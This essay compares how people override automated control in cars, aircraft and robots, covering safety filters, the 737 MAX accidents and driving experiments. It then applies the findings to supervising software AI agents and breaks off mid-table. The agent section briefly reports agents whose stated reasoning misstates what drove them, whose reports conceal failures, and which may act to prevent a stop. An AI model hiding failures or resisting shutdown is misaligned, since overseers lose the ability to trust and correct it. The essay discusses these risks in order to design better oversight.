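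| Remaining margin | Braking the filter adds if the driver does not brake |
|---:|---:|
| 5 metres | None |
| 2 metres | 0.8 metres per second squared |
| 1 metre | 4.4 metres per second squared |
| 0 | 8 metres per second squared (full braking) |

In this example, the gradual braking begins only about a ninth of a second before the last-resort filter would act. With a γ of 0.95, it would begin 13 metres before the limit, which would give the driver more notice but interfere with more harmless commands.

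Neither filter lets the person cross the limit. Both restrict commands to those the software rates as safe, and the person's wishes affect only the choice among these. A driver who presses the accelerator harder near the wall gains no authority. In the terms used for protection systems, both are hard protection at the boundary, even if the smaller corrections feel gentle. In *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, a Princeton summary of the work, d'Oleire Uquillas says drivers can skim the edge but never cross it.

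The smallest-change filter is a kind of blend. The Princeton team first searched among all possible commands, but errors in the learned safety value made the results unsatisfactory. They then restricted the search to 2,000 commands on the straight line between the driver's command and the safest one. Every point on that line is a weighted average of the two, so the filter in effect picks the largest α that passes the safety test. If the safety value is right, checking each average before using it avoids the averaging failure.

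That value can be wrong. The team trained a neural network in a racing simulator for more than three weeks to estimate it, and acknowledges that any theoretical guarantee depends on the network's accuracy. Cubuktepe and colleagues offer a more formal guarantee for whole sequences of actions. Their software finds the behaviour closest to the person's that meets a written requirement with a chosen probability. One such requirement is that a wheelchair reach the exit of a room without hitting a moving vacuum cleaner. This guarantee also holds only within a model of the robot, its surroundings and the way people steer.

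The failure set may also leave out what the person cares about. On the race track, it includes both leaving the track and touching another car, and measures each by distance. A driver who would rather run onto the grass than hit a car cannot set the filter to treat a collision as worse. A designer who wants such a driver to be able to overrule the filter could add a release, for example a firm press on a pedal that suspends it, but some drivers will use the release when they are mistaken. UN Regulation 79 already requires an override for steering in road cars, which these filters lack.

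### The Princeton racing study

Lidard and colleagues tested the filters on 83 people in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The track was a model of Silverstone, and each driver had one slower car to overtake. Everyone first drove for five minutes without help. In a second session of ten minutes, 29 people had the smallest-change filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had none. All participants knew only that they might receive AI assistance. Everyone then drove for another five minutes without help.

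| Measure | Smallest-change filter compared with no filter | Compared with the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fewer departures from the track and fewer failures overall; no significant difference in collisions | No significant difference |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Higher |
| Comfort | No significant difference | Smoother driving and higher ratings |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |

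Failures with the smallest-change filter were close to zero. It intervened for more of the session than the last-resort filter (30.3% compared with 19.7%) but changed the drivers' commands less. The average change was 0.184 compared with 0.305, on a scale that combines steering, accelerator and brake, each running from −1 to +1. These averages appear to include the moments without any intervention. If so, the average change during an intervention was about 0.61 with the smallest-change filter and 1.55 with the last-resort filter.

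This is good evidence that many small corrections can feel better than a few large ones. Drivers with the last-resort filter reported feeling less in control than in their first session. The simulator's lack of a moving seat probably matters too, because drivers rated smoothness by what they saw and felt through the controls.

The evidence is weaker for the team's claim that its filter does not reduce drivers' feeling of control compared with driving alone. Unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for both control and smoothness. With groups of this size, a difference that is not statistically significant could still be large enough to matter. A proper test would first specify the largest loss that counts as negligible.

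The team's measure of control also does not capture whether the driver can override the filter. They treat agency as a matter of degree and measure it by how closely the car's commands match the driver's. A filter can score very well on this measure and still block the one command the driver most needs. No session included a deliberately faulty filter or a situation in which crossing the limit would have been right, so the study shows how people respond to corrections that are mostly justified.

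Drivers showed slight signs of coming to rely on the help. Average lap times improved in both filter groups during the second session and worsened in the third, when the filter was off, while the unassisted group kept improving. These differences were not statistically significant. The team suggest adding earlier cues that coach the driver without affecting the controls, so that drivers would get an advisory warning before the filter intervenes.

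### Aircraft limits that yield and limits that do not

Airliners have used both kinds of limit for decades. On the Airbus A320 and its successors, flight computers interpret the pilot's stick movements and, in their normal mode, keep the aircraft within certain limits. However far the pilot moves the stick, the A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees, pull more than 2.5 g with its flaps up, or raise its nose far enough relative to the airflow to stall.

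The Boeing 777 also has computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, but the pilot can exceed their limits by applying more force. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards a shallower bank, but the pilot can bank more steeply by turning the wheel against that force. Flying too slowly likewise requires a sustained pull on the control column.

An unyielding limit lets a pilot react quickly without judging exactly how much the aircraft can take. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest climb available without stalling. With a yielding limit, the pilot can pull too far and has to judge where to stop, though the force on the controls helps.

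The argument for automation that yields to the pilot is that exceeding a limit sometimes does less harm than obeying it. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control over the Pacific and pulled out of the dive at about 5 g, twice the A320's limit. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed safely. The accident does not settle the argument, because a strict limit might have prevented the recovery, but automatic protection might also have prevented the dive.

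False sensor readings are a more direct problem for a hard limit. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in position during the climb out of Bilbao. Because the two false readings agreed, the computers acted as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed its nose down. It lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent. They had to keep pulling the stick back until they switched off an air-data unit, which put the flight controls into a mode without this stall protection.

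The Airbus pilots could therefore override the system, but they had to switch off part of it instead of overpowering it. They had to understand the fault and know which unit to switch off, and they were high enough to have time to work this out. Applying force to the controls is a much quicker way to override a system, provided that the force can overpower it. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, repeated automatic nose-down trim prevented the pilots from doing so.

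## Testing whether people can still override

The 737 MAX pilots had another way to override the automatic trim, and Boeing's safety assessment relied on them using it quickly. An available override can still fail in a cockpit or a car, because it depends on what people notice, how fast they act and whether they are right. To test an override, designers have to cause failures on purpose and record what people do.

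### What Boeing assumed about its pilots

The MAX had software called MCAS that tilted the tailplane to push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Pilots could stop it for a moment with switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. To stop it for good, they had to flip two cut-out switches between the seats and then turn a wheel by hand to adjust the tailplane.

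Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to unwanted trim within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board also found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the unwanted trim without simulating the sensor failure that could cause it. In both accidents, the false sensor reading also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the trim was only one of several things the pilots had to make sense of.

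On the Lion Air flight in October 2018, the captain countered MCAS's nose-down trim more than twenty times but never used the cut-out switches. He then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less, and the aircraft dived into the sea. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew used the switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two accidents killed 346 people.

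Another Lion Air crew had the same fault in the same aircraft the day before it crashed. They used the switches and landed safely, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help. The override could therefore work, but one success is little evidence of how often ordinary crews would manage it. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors. It acts only once each time the nose gets too high and never trims so far that pilots can't hold the nose up with the control column, so they no longer have to diagnose the fault before they can resist it.

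### Separate faults for the person and the machine

A test of override needs situations in which the machine is wrong and the person could know it, and others in which the person is wrong and the machine is right. The Tsukuba experiments, which assumed a machine that made no errors, covered only the second kind. A fuller test might go as follows:

1. Define a successful override in advance: what the person must do, how quickly, and what the vehicle must then do.
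2. Let the person and the machine each do the task alone, to check that each can handle the dangers it detects.
3. Hide some dangers from the machine and others from the person, in random order. Add some false dangers that only the machine detects.
4. Compare designs on the same task with the same faults and the same underlying automation, changing only how the person and the machine share control.
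5. Record the person's actions and their timing as well as the outcome.

A test should introduce a fault at the point where a real one would occur. *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022) describes a test in which, after eight minutes of driving, the experimenters sent the software a false distance of 1,000 metres to the car ahead. In one design, the machine then pressed the accelerator itself, while in the other, the driver worked the pedal and felt it become less stiff. The experimenters would have missed this difference if they had simply switched off the assistance. Boeing's tests had a similar weakness, because they reproduced the unwanted trim but not the false reading that caused it.

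Testers then need to count two kinds of error. A missed override occurs when the machine is wrong and the person fails to override it, and a wrong override occurs when the person overrides a machine that is right. To get the two rates, testers divide missed overrides by the number of cases in which the machine was wrong, and wrong overrides by the number in which it was right. Neither rate is informative alone, because someone who always obeys the machine makes no wrong overrides and someone who always overrides it has no missed ones. The same counts work for advisory warnings, where ignoring a true warning is a wrong override and obeying a false one is a missed override.

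Missed overrides also have different causes. The person may not have noticed the error, may have acted too late, or may have acted in time but with too little influence to override the machine. A clearer signal might help people notice errors, and a slower intervention might give them time to act. If they act in time but can't prevail, the machine should have less authority. In a blend, they may fail to prevail because their input has a low arbitration weight.

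The crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 shows how much damage a wrong override can do. In February 2009 its crew let the aircraft slow too much on the approach to Buffalo, New York. The control column began to vibrate to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. The usual response is to lower the nose, but the captain pulled the column back. The aircraft had not been close to stalling when the vibration began, but his pull made it stall. A second device then pushed the column forward three times, and each time he pulled against it. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died.

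In this case, the captain first acted against a correct warning and then overpowered a correct soft protection. The NTSB thought his actions were consistent with startle and confusion. It also found that the airline had not demonstrated the device that pushes the column in its simulator training. A stronger push might have saved the aircraft, but the same strength could be fatal after a false sensor reading, as the MAX accidents showed. A tester who counted only missed overrides would have rated the column a success because it yielded to the captain.

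### The Michigan driving experiment

In *Who's the Boss?* (2020), Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues introduced faults for both the driver and the automation. At the University of Michigan, 11 people aged 23 to 40 drove a simulated military vehicle along a winding road at a constant 36 kilometres an hour. Each run lasted about 90 seconds and had ten obstacles on the centre line, each appearing at a distance of 40 metres (four seconds). The experimenters kept two obstacles off the driver's screen and withheld the positions of two others from the automation. The driver and the automation could both detect the remaining six.

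The experiment compared three designs, and everyone made three runs with each:

- **Automatic takeover:** the person drove, and the machine took over the steering when it predicted a collision.
- **Haptic shared control:** both applied force to the steering wheel throughout.
- **Push-button autopilot:** the machine drove, and the person could take over by pressing a button on the wheel.

| Who could detect the obstacle | Hits with automatic takeover | Hits with haptic shared control | Hits with push-button autopilot |
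|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the machine | 19 of 66 | 3 of 66 | 4 of 66 |
| Only the driver | 0 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 1 of 66 |
| Both | 3 of 198 | 1 of 198 | 5 of 198 |
| All obstacles | 22 of 330 | 6 of 330 | 10 of 330 |

Drivers on their own hit all 66 obstacles they could not see and none of the 264 they could. The automation alone hit all 6 it could not detect and none of the 24 it could. All three designs prevented most of the collisions that the driver or the automation would have had alone, but also led to 9 hits on obstacles that both could detect.

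Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the 19 hits to drivers who were often unwilling to let go of the steering wheel. When the machine intervened for an obstacle the driver could not see, the driver held on and prevented or delayed the manoeuvre. The motor was meant to be strong enough to take control, but the wheel was still connected to the steering, so drivers could overpower it. The automatic takeover was therefore soft protection in practice, and most of the 19 hits were probably wrong overrides.

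The autopilot was already steering when it reached an obstacle the driver couldn't see, and drivers let it continue. Drivers using haptic shared control had their hands on the wheel, as in the automatic takeover, but had felt the machine steering all along. Drivers may find a sudden pull for no visible reason harder to accept than another push from a machine that has been guiding the wheel continuously.

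This result should not count against hard protection in general. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that a steer-by-wire car could carry out the manoeuvre without moving the driver's steering wheel. When Muslim and Itoh's simulator cancelled the driver's steering in this way, drivers had no collisions with cars that the sensors covered.

The zero in the second row comes from cases where drivers had nothing to override. With automatic takeover, the driver was already steering, and the machine did nothing about obstacles it failed to detect. Drivers avoided all 66 of those obstacles. Only the other two designs tested whether people could correct an active machine, and they produced three hits in 132.

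The number of hits doesn't capture all of the difficulty. For obstacles that only the driver could see, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how far the vehicle was from the obstacle when it first moved a metre off the centre line. The average was 11.0 metres with automatic takeover, 9.7 with haptic shared control and 8.3 with the autopilot. The 2.7-metre difference between automatic takeover and the autopilot is equivalent to about 0.27 seconds. Autopilot drivers also swerved more widely. They needed time to realise that the machine had missed something and to press the button, and then steered less efficiently. These averages exclude obstacles that drivers hit, so they make designs with many hits look slightly better than they were.

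#### What the statistics support

The overall effect of design on hits was not statistically significant (p = 0.398), although the totals were 22, 6 and 10. The interaction between design and fault was significant (p = 0.036), so the effect of the design depended on who could detect the obstacle. The designs differed reliably only when the driver could not see it. In that case, automatic takeover did worse than both haptic shared control (p = 0.0007) and the autopilot (p = 0.001), which did not differ significantly from each other.

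The non-significant overall effect is therefore poor evidence that the designs are equally safe. It averages over three situations, two of which had hardly any hits. The analysis also used logistic regression, which estimates odds on a logarithmic scale and becomes very uncertain when a group has no hits, as one group did here. This probably weakened the evidence further.

The totals also depend on how often the experimenters chose to inject each fault. Suppose that of 1,000 obstacles, only the machine could detect 20, only the driver could detect 180, and both could detect 800. At the rates in the table, there would be about 18 hits with automatic takeover, 10 with haptic shared control and 24 with the autopilot. Automatic takeover would do better than the autopilot, reversing their order in the experiment. These figures are not a forecast, because they are based on only a few hits in the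 experiment. Testers should report results for each kind of fault separately and combine them only with a realistic estimate of how often each fault occurs.

#### The limits of 11 drivers and a small screen

Ten of the 11 drivers were men. The drivers watched a 50-centimetre monitor from a seat that did not move, and they could not brake. They also knew that every run would include two obstacles of each hidden kind, which kept them more alert than drivers who have gone months without a fault. On the other hand, the faults came with no alarm, and drivers had little time to recover before the next obstacle.

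Even with no failures in 66 independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 4.4% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure. An experimenter can reach that number by exposing each person to many faults, but people then come to expect faults. If each person gets only one, the experiment needs about 300 people. A practical compromise would be to compare designs using frequent faults, then test the best one on a larger group with a single unannounced fault per person.

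The experiment also never tested a fault in which the machine swerved to avoid an obstacle that wasn't there. More importantly, it had no condition with only a warning and none with software blending, so the good result for haptic shared control may not carry over to either. Experimenters could compare the two by adding a buzzer that doesn't affect the steering and a steer-by-wire mode that averages the driver's and the machine's commands, then testing both with the same obstacles and faults.

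### Slower reactions when a machine usually acts

People may also react more slowly just because they expect the machine to act. Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues (2025) tested this with 40 people in *Sharing control with a machine impairs human response inhibition*. As Patrick Bissett described the task on the podcast Remaining Human, people pressed a force-sensitive key to follow something on a screen, a little like holding a steady speed with a pedal, and had to stop pressing when the screen turned red. In some parts of the experiment, the researchers told them that an AI would stop for them most of the time, but not always.

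When the AI failed to stop, people took longer to stop than when they alone were responsible for stopping. Bissett said nearly everyone showed this effect. They were watching the screen, had no phone to distract them and were already pressing the key, so the usual explanations, inattention or having their hands off the controls, do not fit well.

Bissett allowed that the delay might be neglect, but there are at least two other explanations. Expecting the machine to stop may slow the act of stopping itself, or people may wait briefly to see whether the machine will do it. Waiting would be a sensible way to save effort if the machine usually stops, but the delay is just as dangerous when it does not. The task was much simpler than driving, and the stop signal was always right, so the experiment is better evidence of slower reactions than of poorer judgement.

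Driving studies have found delays too. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes an experiment in which a strong crosswind pushed cars towards the oncoming lane. Drivers using partial automation took an average of 1.27 seconds to steer, compared with 0.69 seconds for those driving manually. The paper also cites evidence that drivers who have used a system before and know its limits can brake about as quickly as when driving manually.

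Witt, Raisch and colleagues, in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, simulated steering faults on a highway in Arizona. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat made the car drift towards the hard shoulder while the driver's hands were off the wheel. In the 18 cases with usable video, drivers responded in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds and regained control every time, though several cars crossed the lane marking with one wheel. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 41 metres in 1.4 seconds.

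Drivers responded faster when a warning accompanied the drift. However, every driver experienced the drift with a warning first and the one without it later, so the order may have affected the response times. Practice should have made the second response faster, but the first drift may have taught drivers to wait for a warning. The safety drivers triggered a fault only when the driver was attentive and the road nearby was clear, which was necessary for safety. The results therefore show what drivers can do under good conditions, and a design that needs faster reactions than those measured here should not rely on the driver.

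#### Automation bias and dependence

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine to save mental effort. It can lead people to follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). De Winter and colleagues describe an experiment on monitoring a spacecraft's life support in which the operators who made more errors of commission were also less likely to check the raw data.

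A more reliable machine can make this worse. In another experiment that de Winter and colleagues cite, drivers whose automation had always worked took over with less time left before a collision than drivers whose automation had worked half the time. People had good reason to trust a machine that had never failed, but that trust made its first failure more dangerous. The Michigan drivers, whose machine missed one obstacle in five, probably depended on it much less than owners of a good commercial system would depend on theirs. Testing with frequent faults can therefore make human override look more dependable than it is.

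False alarms can have the opposite effect, so testers should vary how reliable the machine is before the critical fault and count both missed and wrong overrides. They should not test only newcomers, who have no reason to trust or distrust the machine.

### Feeling in control and having control

Asking people whether they felt in control, as designers often do, is a poor substitute for testing an override. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured both how in control people felt and how they behaved. They studied meaningful human control, the idea that an automated system should respond to relevant human reasons and that at least one person should be responsible for what it does.

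Twenty-four drivers at Delft University of Technology wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour. Once in every automated drive, the machine followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. Each driver made four drives with haptic shared control and four with traded control. Under traded control, the machine gave up the steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, and gradually took it back after the torque had stayed below that level for a second.

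Drivers reacted sooner with haptic shared control, used a lower maximum force and left more time before a possible collision with the motorcyclist. The difference in reaction times is partly due to how they were measured. With haptic shared control, the software registered a response when driver and machine pushed against each other, so hands that merely resisted the turning wheel could count. In the other design, it registered a response when the driver took authority. The time-to-collision result does not have this problem and also favors haptic shared control, though the evidence for it is weaker (p = 0.03).

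George and colleagues expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control, but within the range they observed, slower reactions went with higher ratings of control. A strong feeling of control might make people complacent, but the researchers doubt this explanation because haptic shared control had both higher ratings and faster reactions. Complacency could still slow some drivers within each design, though, even if one design is faster overall. George and colleagues suggest instead that people who react late have to make larger corrections, which give them a stronger feeling of having acted.

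The link could also be a coincidence, because the study tested 15 relationships between ratings and behaviour and only one turned out as predicted. Drivers felt that the car understood them less when it pushed against them more. The car followed a fixed path and had no understanding of the driver, so a designer could raise this rating just by making the forces gentler. Ratings like these, and those in the Princeton racing study, may help predict whether people will keep a system switched on, but they can't show whether someone could stop it.

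### The debate over shared and traded control

De Winter and colleagues have debated in front of students at Delft for about ten years which arrangement keeps drivers better able to correct a machine. David Abbink defends haptic shared control, Joost de Winter defends traded control, and Bastiaan Petermeijer looks for common ground. Both sides accept that automation can leave people unaware of the situation, out of practice, bored or suddenly overloaded, and that people may take more risks with it, rely on it too much or refuse to use it.

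Abbink blames traded control for most of these problems. A driver who only supervises gets little information from the controls and must take over suddenly when something fails. Sharing the steering lets the driver feel what the machine is doing. Abbink's best evidence is an experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, in which a sensor failed silently just before a curve. Drivers with haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while everyone who had handed over the steering ran off the road. Abbink would accept traded control once automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to take responsibility for it.

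De Winter replies that a complete failure just before a curve is rare, and that keeping people involved also keeps their errors. He points to a second Michigan experiment, on emergency steering to avoid a pedestrian, with some trials in which the automation steered into oncoming traffic instead. Assuming that it is right in 99% of emergencies and steers into traffic in the other 1%, he estimates the collisions per 1,000 emergencies:

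| Design | Estimated collisions |
|---|---:|
| Fully automatic steering, with the steering wheel disconnected | 10 |
| Strong haptic guidance | 55 |
| Weak haptic guidance | 228 |

He adds that automatic steering would still cause fewer crashes than haptic shared control even if it steered wrongly in a quarter of emergencies. For strong guidance, this can be true only if drivers crashed in at least about 86% of the cases in which the machine steered them into traffic, which means they had almost no usable override. His point is a fair argument against keeping a token override, but it does not show that an override people can really use would be worthless.

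De Winter's calculation also covers only real emergencies, so it leaves out any collisions caused by false interventions at other times. Abbink wants to exclude emergency systems such as automatic braking from the debate because they do something drivers can no longer do themselves. De Winter objects that this excludes the best example of traded control by definition. Emergency braking is good evidence that brief automatic action works, but it does little to show that people can supervise a machine that steers for an hour.

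#### Speeding up and losing practice

Haptic guidance can encourage people to take risks. In one simulator study that de Winter cites, people drove at an average of 113.3 kilometres an hour with guidance and 105.7 without it. The extra speed gives the car about 15% more energy in a crash. The speed increase disappeared when the experimenters made the guidance weaker above a certain speed. People also drove faster in an experiment with adaptive cruise control, so both arrangements have this problem.

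The evidence that automation erodes skill is thin, considering how often people make the claim. De Winter and colleagues describe a simulator study in which short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings. The two groups flew different kinds of aircraft, so lack of practice may not explain the gap. In a 1958 experiment, people who had learned to keep a model aircraft on target performed worse after a break of one or two years, but recovered in about 15 minutes. That is reassuring for someone who plans to resume driving, but not for someone who may have only two seconds to override a machine.

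Haptic guidance may not prevent this loss. De Winter cites research suggesting that physically guiding people through a movement does not help them learn it and can hinder them. It is unknown whether guided drivers lose less skill than drivers who only supervise. To find out, researchers would have to follow both groups for months or years and then test them without assistance.

#### Where each arrangement may work

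Petermeijer thinks the choice between traded and shared control depends on how complex the surroundings are and how much warning the machine can give. On a simple road, where the car can warn the driver early or bring itself to safety, he would use traded control. Where the machine's limits are unclear and it can fail without warning, he prefers shared control because the driver can respond at once. He admits that the curves he draws to show this are hypothetical.

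He also questions Abbink's central claim. A driver with both hands on the wheel may still be thinking about something else, and there is little evidence that haptic shared control prevents this over long periods. Bissett's experiment strengthens this doubt, because people were slower to stop even while watching the screen and pressing the key. But the machine in that experiment only took over the stopping and gave no continuous guidance by touch, so it resembles automatic emergency braking more than Abbink's design.

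On a test track, Petermeijer and others compared traded and shared control, using the same control software for both, by having a car steer uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. With traded control, drivers took over and the automation switched off. With shared control, drivers could correct the path without switching the automation off, but they had to push against the wheel. They preferred shared control. The result covers one easily visible error. A car that fails silently once in several months would test the disagreement much better, but neither side has data from one.

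## Which findings from physical control apply to software agents

In most experiments so far, people used a wheel, pedal or joystick. Someone supervising a software agent has a screen of text and a few buttons, and may look only when a prompt appears. The agent might be answering emails, paying invoices or editing a database. Whether a finding from cars or robots applies to software agents depends on what caused it, and six properties of steering account for most of the findings.

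| Property | Steering a car | Supervising a software agent | Finding that depends on it | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of command | Any angle of the wheel | Mostly separate acts, such as send or delete | Software can blend two commands | Fails, except for some quantities |
| Order of work | Driver and machine act at once | Usually in turns | Drivers accept a machine they have felt steering all along | Fails for most agents |
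| Speed | Seconds to respond | The agent acts very fast but can often wait | Automatic action beats a warning when time is short | Carries over only where waiting does harm |
| Reversibility | None after a collision | Depends on the action | The best design depends on the cost of each kind of error | Carries over, with different costs |
| Perceiving the machine's intention | Force on the hands | Plans, logs and prompts | Drivers who feel the machine react sooner | Untested |
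| Limits on power | The motor has a maximum torque | Permissions and passwords | Drivers can overpower a weak enough motor | Fails, though permissions may do a similar job |

### Why commands to an agent rarely average

If a person wants to email a contract to A and the agent is about to send it to B, the blending formula can't be applied, because there is no recipient between A and B. Software could choose one at random, as Cubuktepe and colleagues do with robot movements, but the contract would still sometimes go to B. Sending it to both would carry out both commands, which is the worst result if the contract is confidential. Sending it to nobody would veto both commands instead of blending them.

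Even numerical values cannot always be blended sensibly. If an invoice is for £200 and the agent misreads it as £2,000, an equally weighted average gives a payment of £1,100, which is wrong on either reading. Averaging two safe paths round an obstacle fails in the same way. Blending makes sense only if the values in between would also be acceptable, as they might be for the share of a budget spent on advertising.

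A person's commands can be blended with an agent's even when the agent contains a language model. *SAPS* (2026) blends a robot operator's commands with those of a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. This works because movements can be intermediate between the operator's command and the model's. Blending is not possible when a similar model's output is a click on "send", because there is no intermediate action between clicking and not clicking.

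The Princeton drivers preferred many small corrections to a few large ones. That finding doesn't carry over to software agents either, because software cannot slightly correct the deletion of a file.

### Working in turns, with time to wait

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, advise designers to specify whether people and agents work simultaneously or one after the other, and whether they have to be present at the same time. Many agents take a task, work on it alone and come back with a question or a result, which is traded control. Even when both work simultaneously, they may not share control of any task, for example when a person analyses data while the agent summarises reports.

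Designers can therefore learn little about most agents from the Michigan drivers' readiness to let a machine continue when it was already steering. The known problems of traded control, such as mode errors, are more relevant. For example, a person might start editing a file because they wrongly think the agent has finished with it.

Speed works differently in software. An agent may send fifty emails before its user has read the first, but designers can also make it wait. A car closing on another car cannot pause while the driver thinks, whereas an email can usually sit unsent for an hour. This changes Inagaki and Sheridan's probability argument, in which a warning works only if the driver responds. If an agent needs permission to act, an unanswered prompt blocks the action. The chance of preventing a harmful action is then:

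P(software flags the action) × P(person does not approve it)

Under this rule, flagged actions don't run without approval, so a supervisor can fall asleep safely, unlike a driver. The risk comes from people who approve actions without reading them. If the software flags 95% of harmful actions and people approve 40% of those, the system prevents 57% of all harmful actions.

Making an agent wait may also do harm if it is fighting off an intruder in a computer network or is halfway through moving a database. The original case for automatic action still holds in such situations. Checking every step may also take too long. If an agent takes 120 steps in ten minutes and a person needs 30 seconds to check each, the checking takes an hour. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, say that agents already produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than users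 can meaningfully review them.

### Harm that can be undone

A person can often undo an agent's mistake by restoring an earlier version of a document. In the invented example with costs, suppose that this recovers 90% of the harm, which cuts the loss from 100 units to 10, and that a false intervention nobody corrects costs 150. The expected losses per flagged danger are then:

| Harm | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection |
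|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permanent | 36 | 16.5 | 15 |
| 90% recoverable | 3.6 | 4.35 | 15 |

Hard protection goes from the best choice to the worst, even though neither the machine nor the person has become more accurate. The method of weighing one error against another therefore applies to agents as well as cars, but a design copied from a car may be wrong for an agent.

The calculation depends on somebody noticing the harm while it is still recoverable. If an agent put wrong figures into a spreadsheet last month, people may have since made decisions based on them. Some software actions, such as sending a password to a stranger, are as irreversible as a crash. An agent that can both edit documents and send messages probably needs different protection for each.

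### What text conveys and force does not

When a motor pushes the steering wheel, the driver may not know why, but the push they feel is the motor's action itself. A software agent's written plan is separate from its actions and may not match them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions, and other research in which agents' reports concealed failures. They also cite a study in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

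Text also has the advantage of conveying intentions further ahead than force on a steering wheel can, such as an agent's plan to merge two customer lists and then delete the duplicates. The drivers at Delft who reacted sooner with haptic shared control were responding to a force they felt at that moment, so their result is little evidence about people who read plans. No one has tested whether a live display of an agent's work could produce a similar gain.

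### Limits on what an agent can do

UN Regulation 79 can cap the force a driver needs to override automatic steering because the driver and the motor act on the same wheel. A typed instruction to a software agent has no equivalent force, even when a person writes "stop" in capital letters. An agent's capabilities depend on its tools and accounts, and one that can log in to a bank may be able to spend whatever the account allows.

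*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's agency, its capacity to form an intention and carry it out, from its autonomy, how far its designers mean it to operate without its user. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs unattended all day. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for advice has more agency and less autonomy.

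Restricting an agent's tools and permissions is the nearest equivalent to fitting a weaker motor. The restriction has to be enforced by software that the agent cannot change, because an agent, unlike a spring, may act to prevent a stop. It also has to cover combinations of permissions. Reading private files and sending emails may each be acceptable, but an agent that can do both can leak the files.

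### Combining limits, plans and drafts

A person and an agent can still combine their decisions where an action has an amount or separable parts. In the simplest case, a spending limit, the person sets a maximum and the agent chooses any amount up to it. This resembles a safety filter more than a weighted average, because the limit has no effect until the agent reaches it. A limit of £50 per purchase still allows a hundred purchases for £5,000, so the total needs a limit too. Software can reduce an £800 advertising order to fit a £500 limit, but it cannot buy £500 worth of an £800 plane ticket.

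Medical software already does something similar with prescription amounts. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* describes prescribing systems that fill in a default amount, typically enough for three, five or seven days. The software starts the command, and the doctor can easily change the amount but can also easily accept it without thinking.

A user can combine their plan with an agent's step by step, deleting one step, adding another and leaving the rest. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025) notes that driving research has also begun to look at sharing control over high-level plans, so the two fields may be closest here. Editing single steps is risky because steps depend on each other. If an agent plans to back up a database and then restructure it, a user who deletes the slow backup step makes a safe plan risky. Two people's sensible plans can combine just as badly,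 so a person or a program has to check the combined plan as a whole.

Drafts are easier to share control over because nothing happens until somebody sends them. A person and an agent can edit the same letter with each change marked, and the person can undo any change. The letter may still contradict itself, for instance if the agent promises a refund in one paragraph and the person rules it out in another.

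A filter can also narrow a command by removing parts of it. If an agent addresses a message to three people and the user's permitted list includes only two, the filter sends it only to those two. Narrowing is usually safe for lists of recipients or files to delete, but it is unsafe when the parts must be carried out together, as in a transfer that takes money from one account and pays it into another.

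None of these methods gives the user continuous feedback, as force on a physical control does. A spending total changes only when the agent buys something. A plan shows what the agent intends at the start and may be out of date within a few steps. A filter can work without the user noticing, just as pilots can miss what a blended autopilot contributes.

A shared document comes closest to physical shared control, because the user can watch words appear and type over them, but this works only while the user is reading. Feedback by touch works even when the user is looking elsewhere. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a system that helps a person steer a needle into soft tissue and conveys by touch how deep the needle has gone. A force can represent depth because depth is a single quantity, but it is hard to see what force would represent the difference between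 two recipients of a message. A phone could vibrate at each step the agent takes, but that would only be a very frequent advisory warning.

### Five roles for an agent's user

How much of this a user can do depends on the role the agent's designers give them. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same agent, given the same tools and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

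| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can override it |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and writes summaries while the user runs the project | Ignore or reject its suggestions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | Edit the plan or the results, or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice as it goes | Pause it or request changes; there may be no way to take over |
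| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or the user's consent | Refuse consent |
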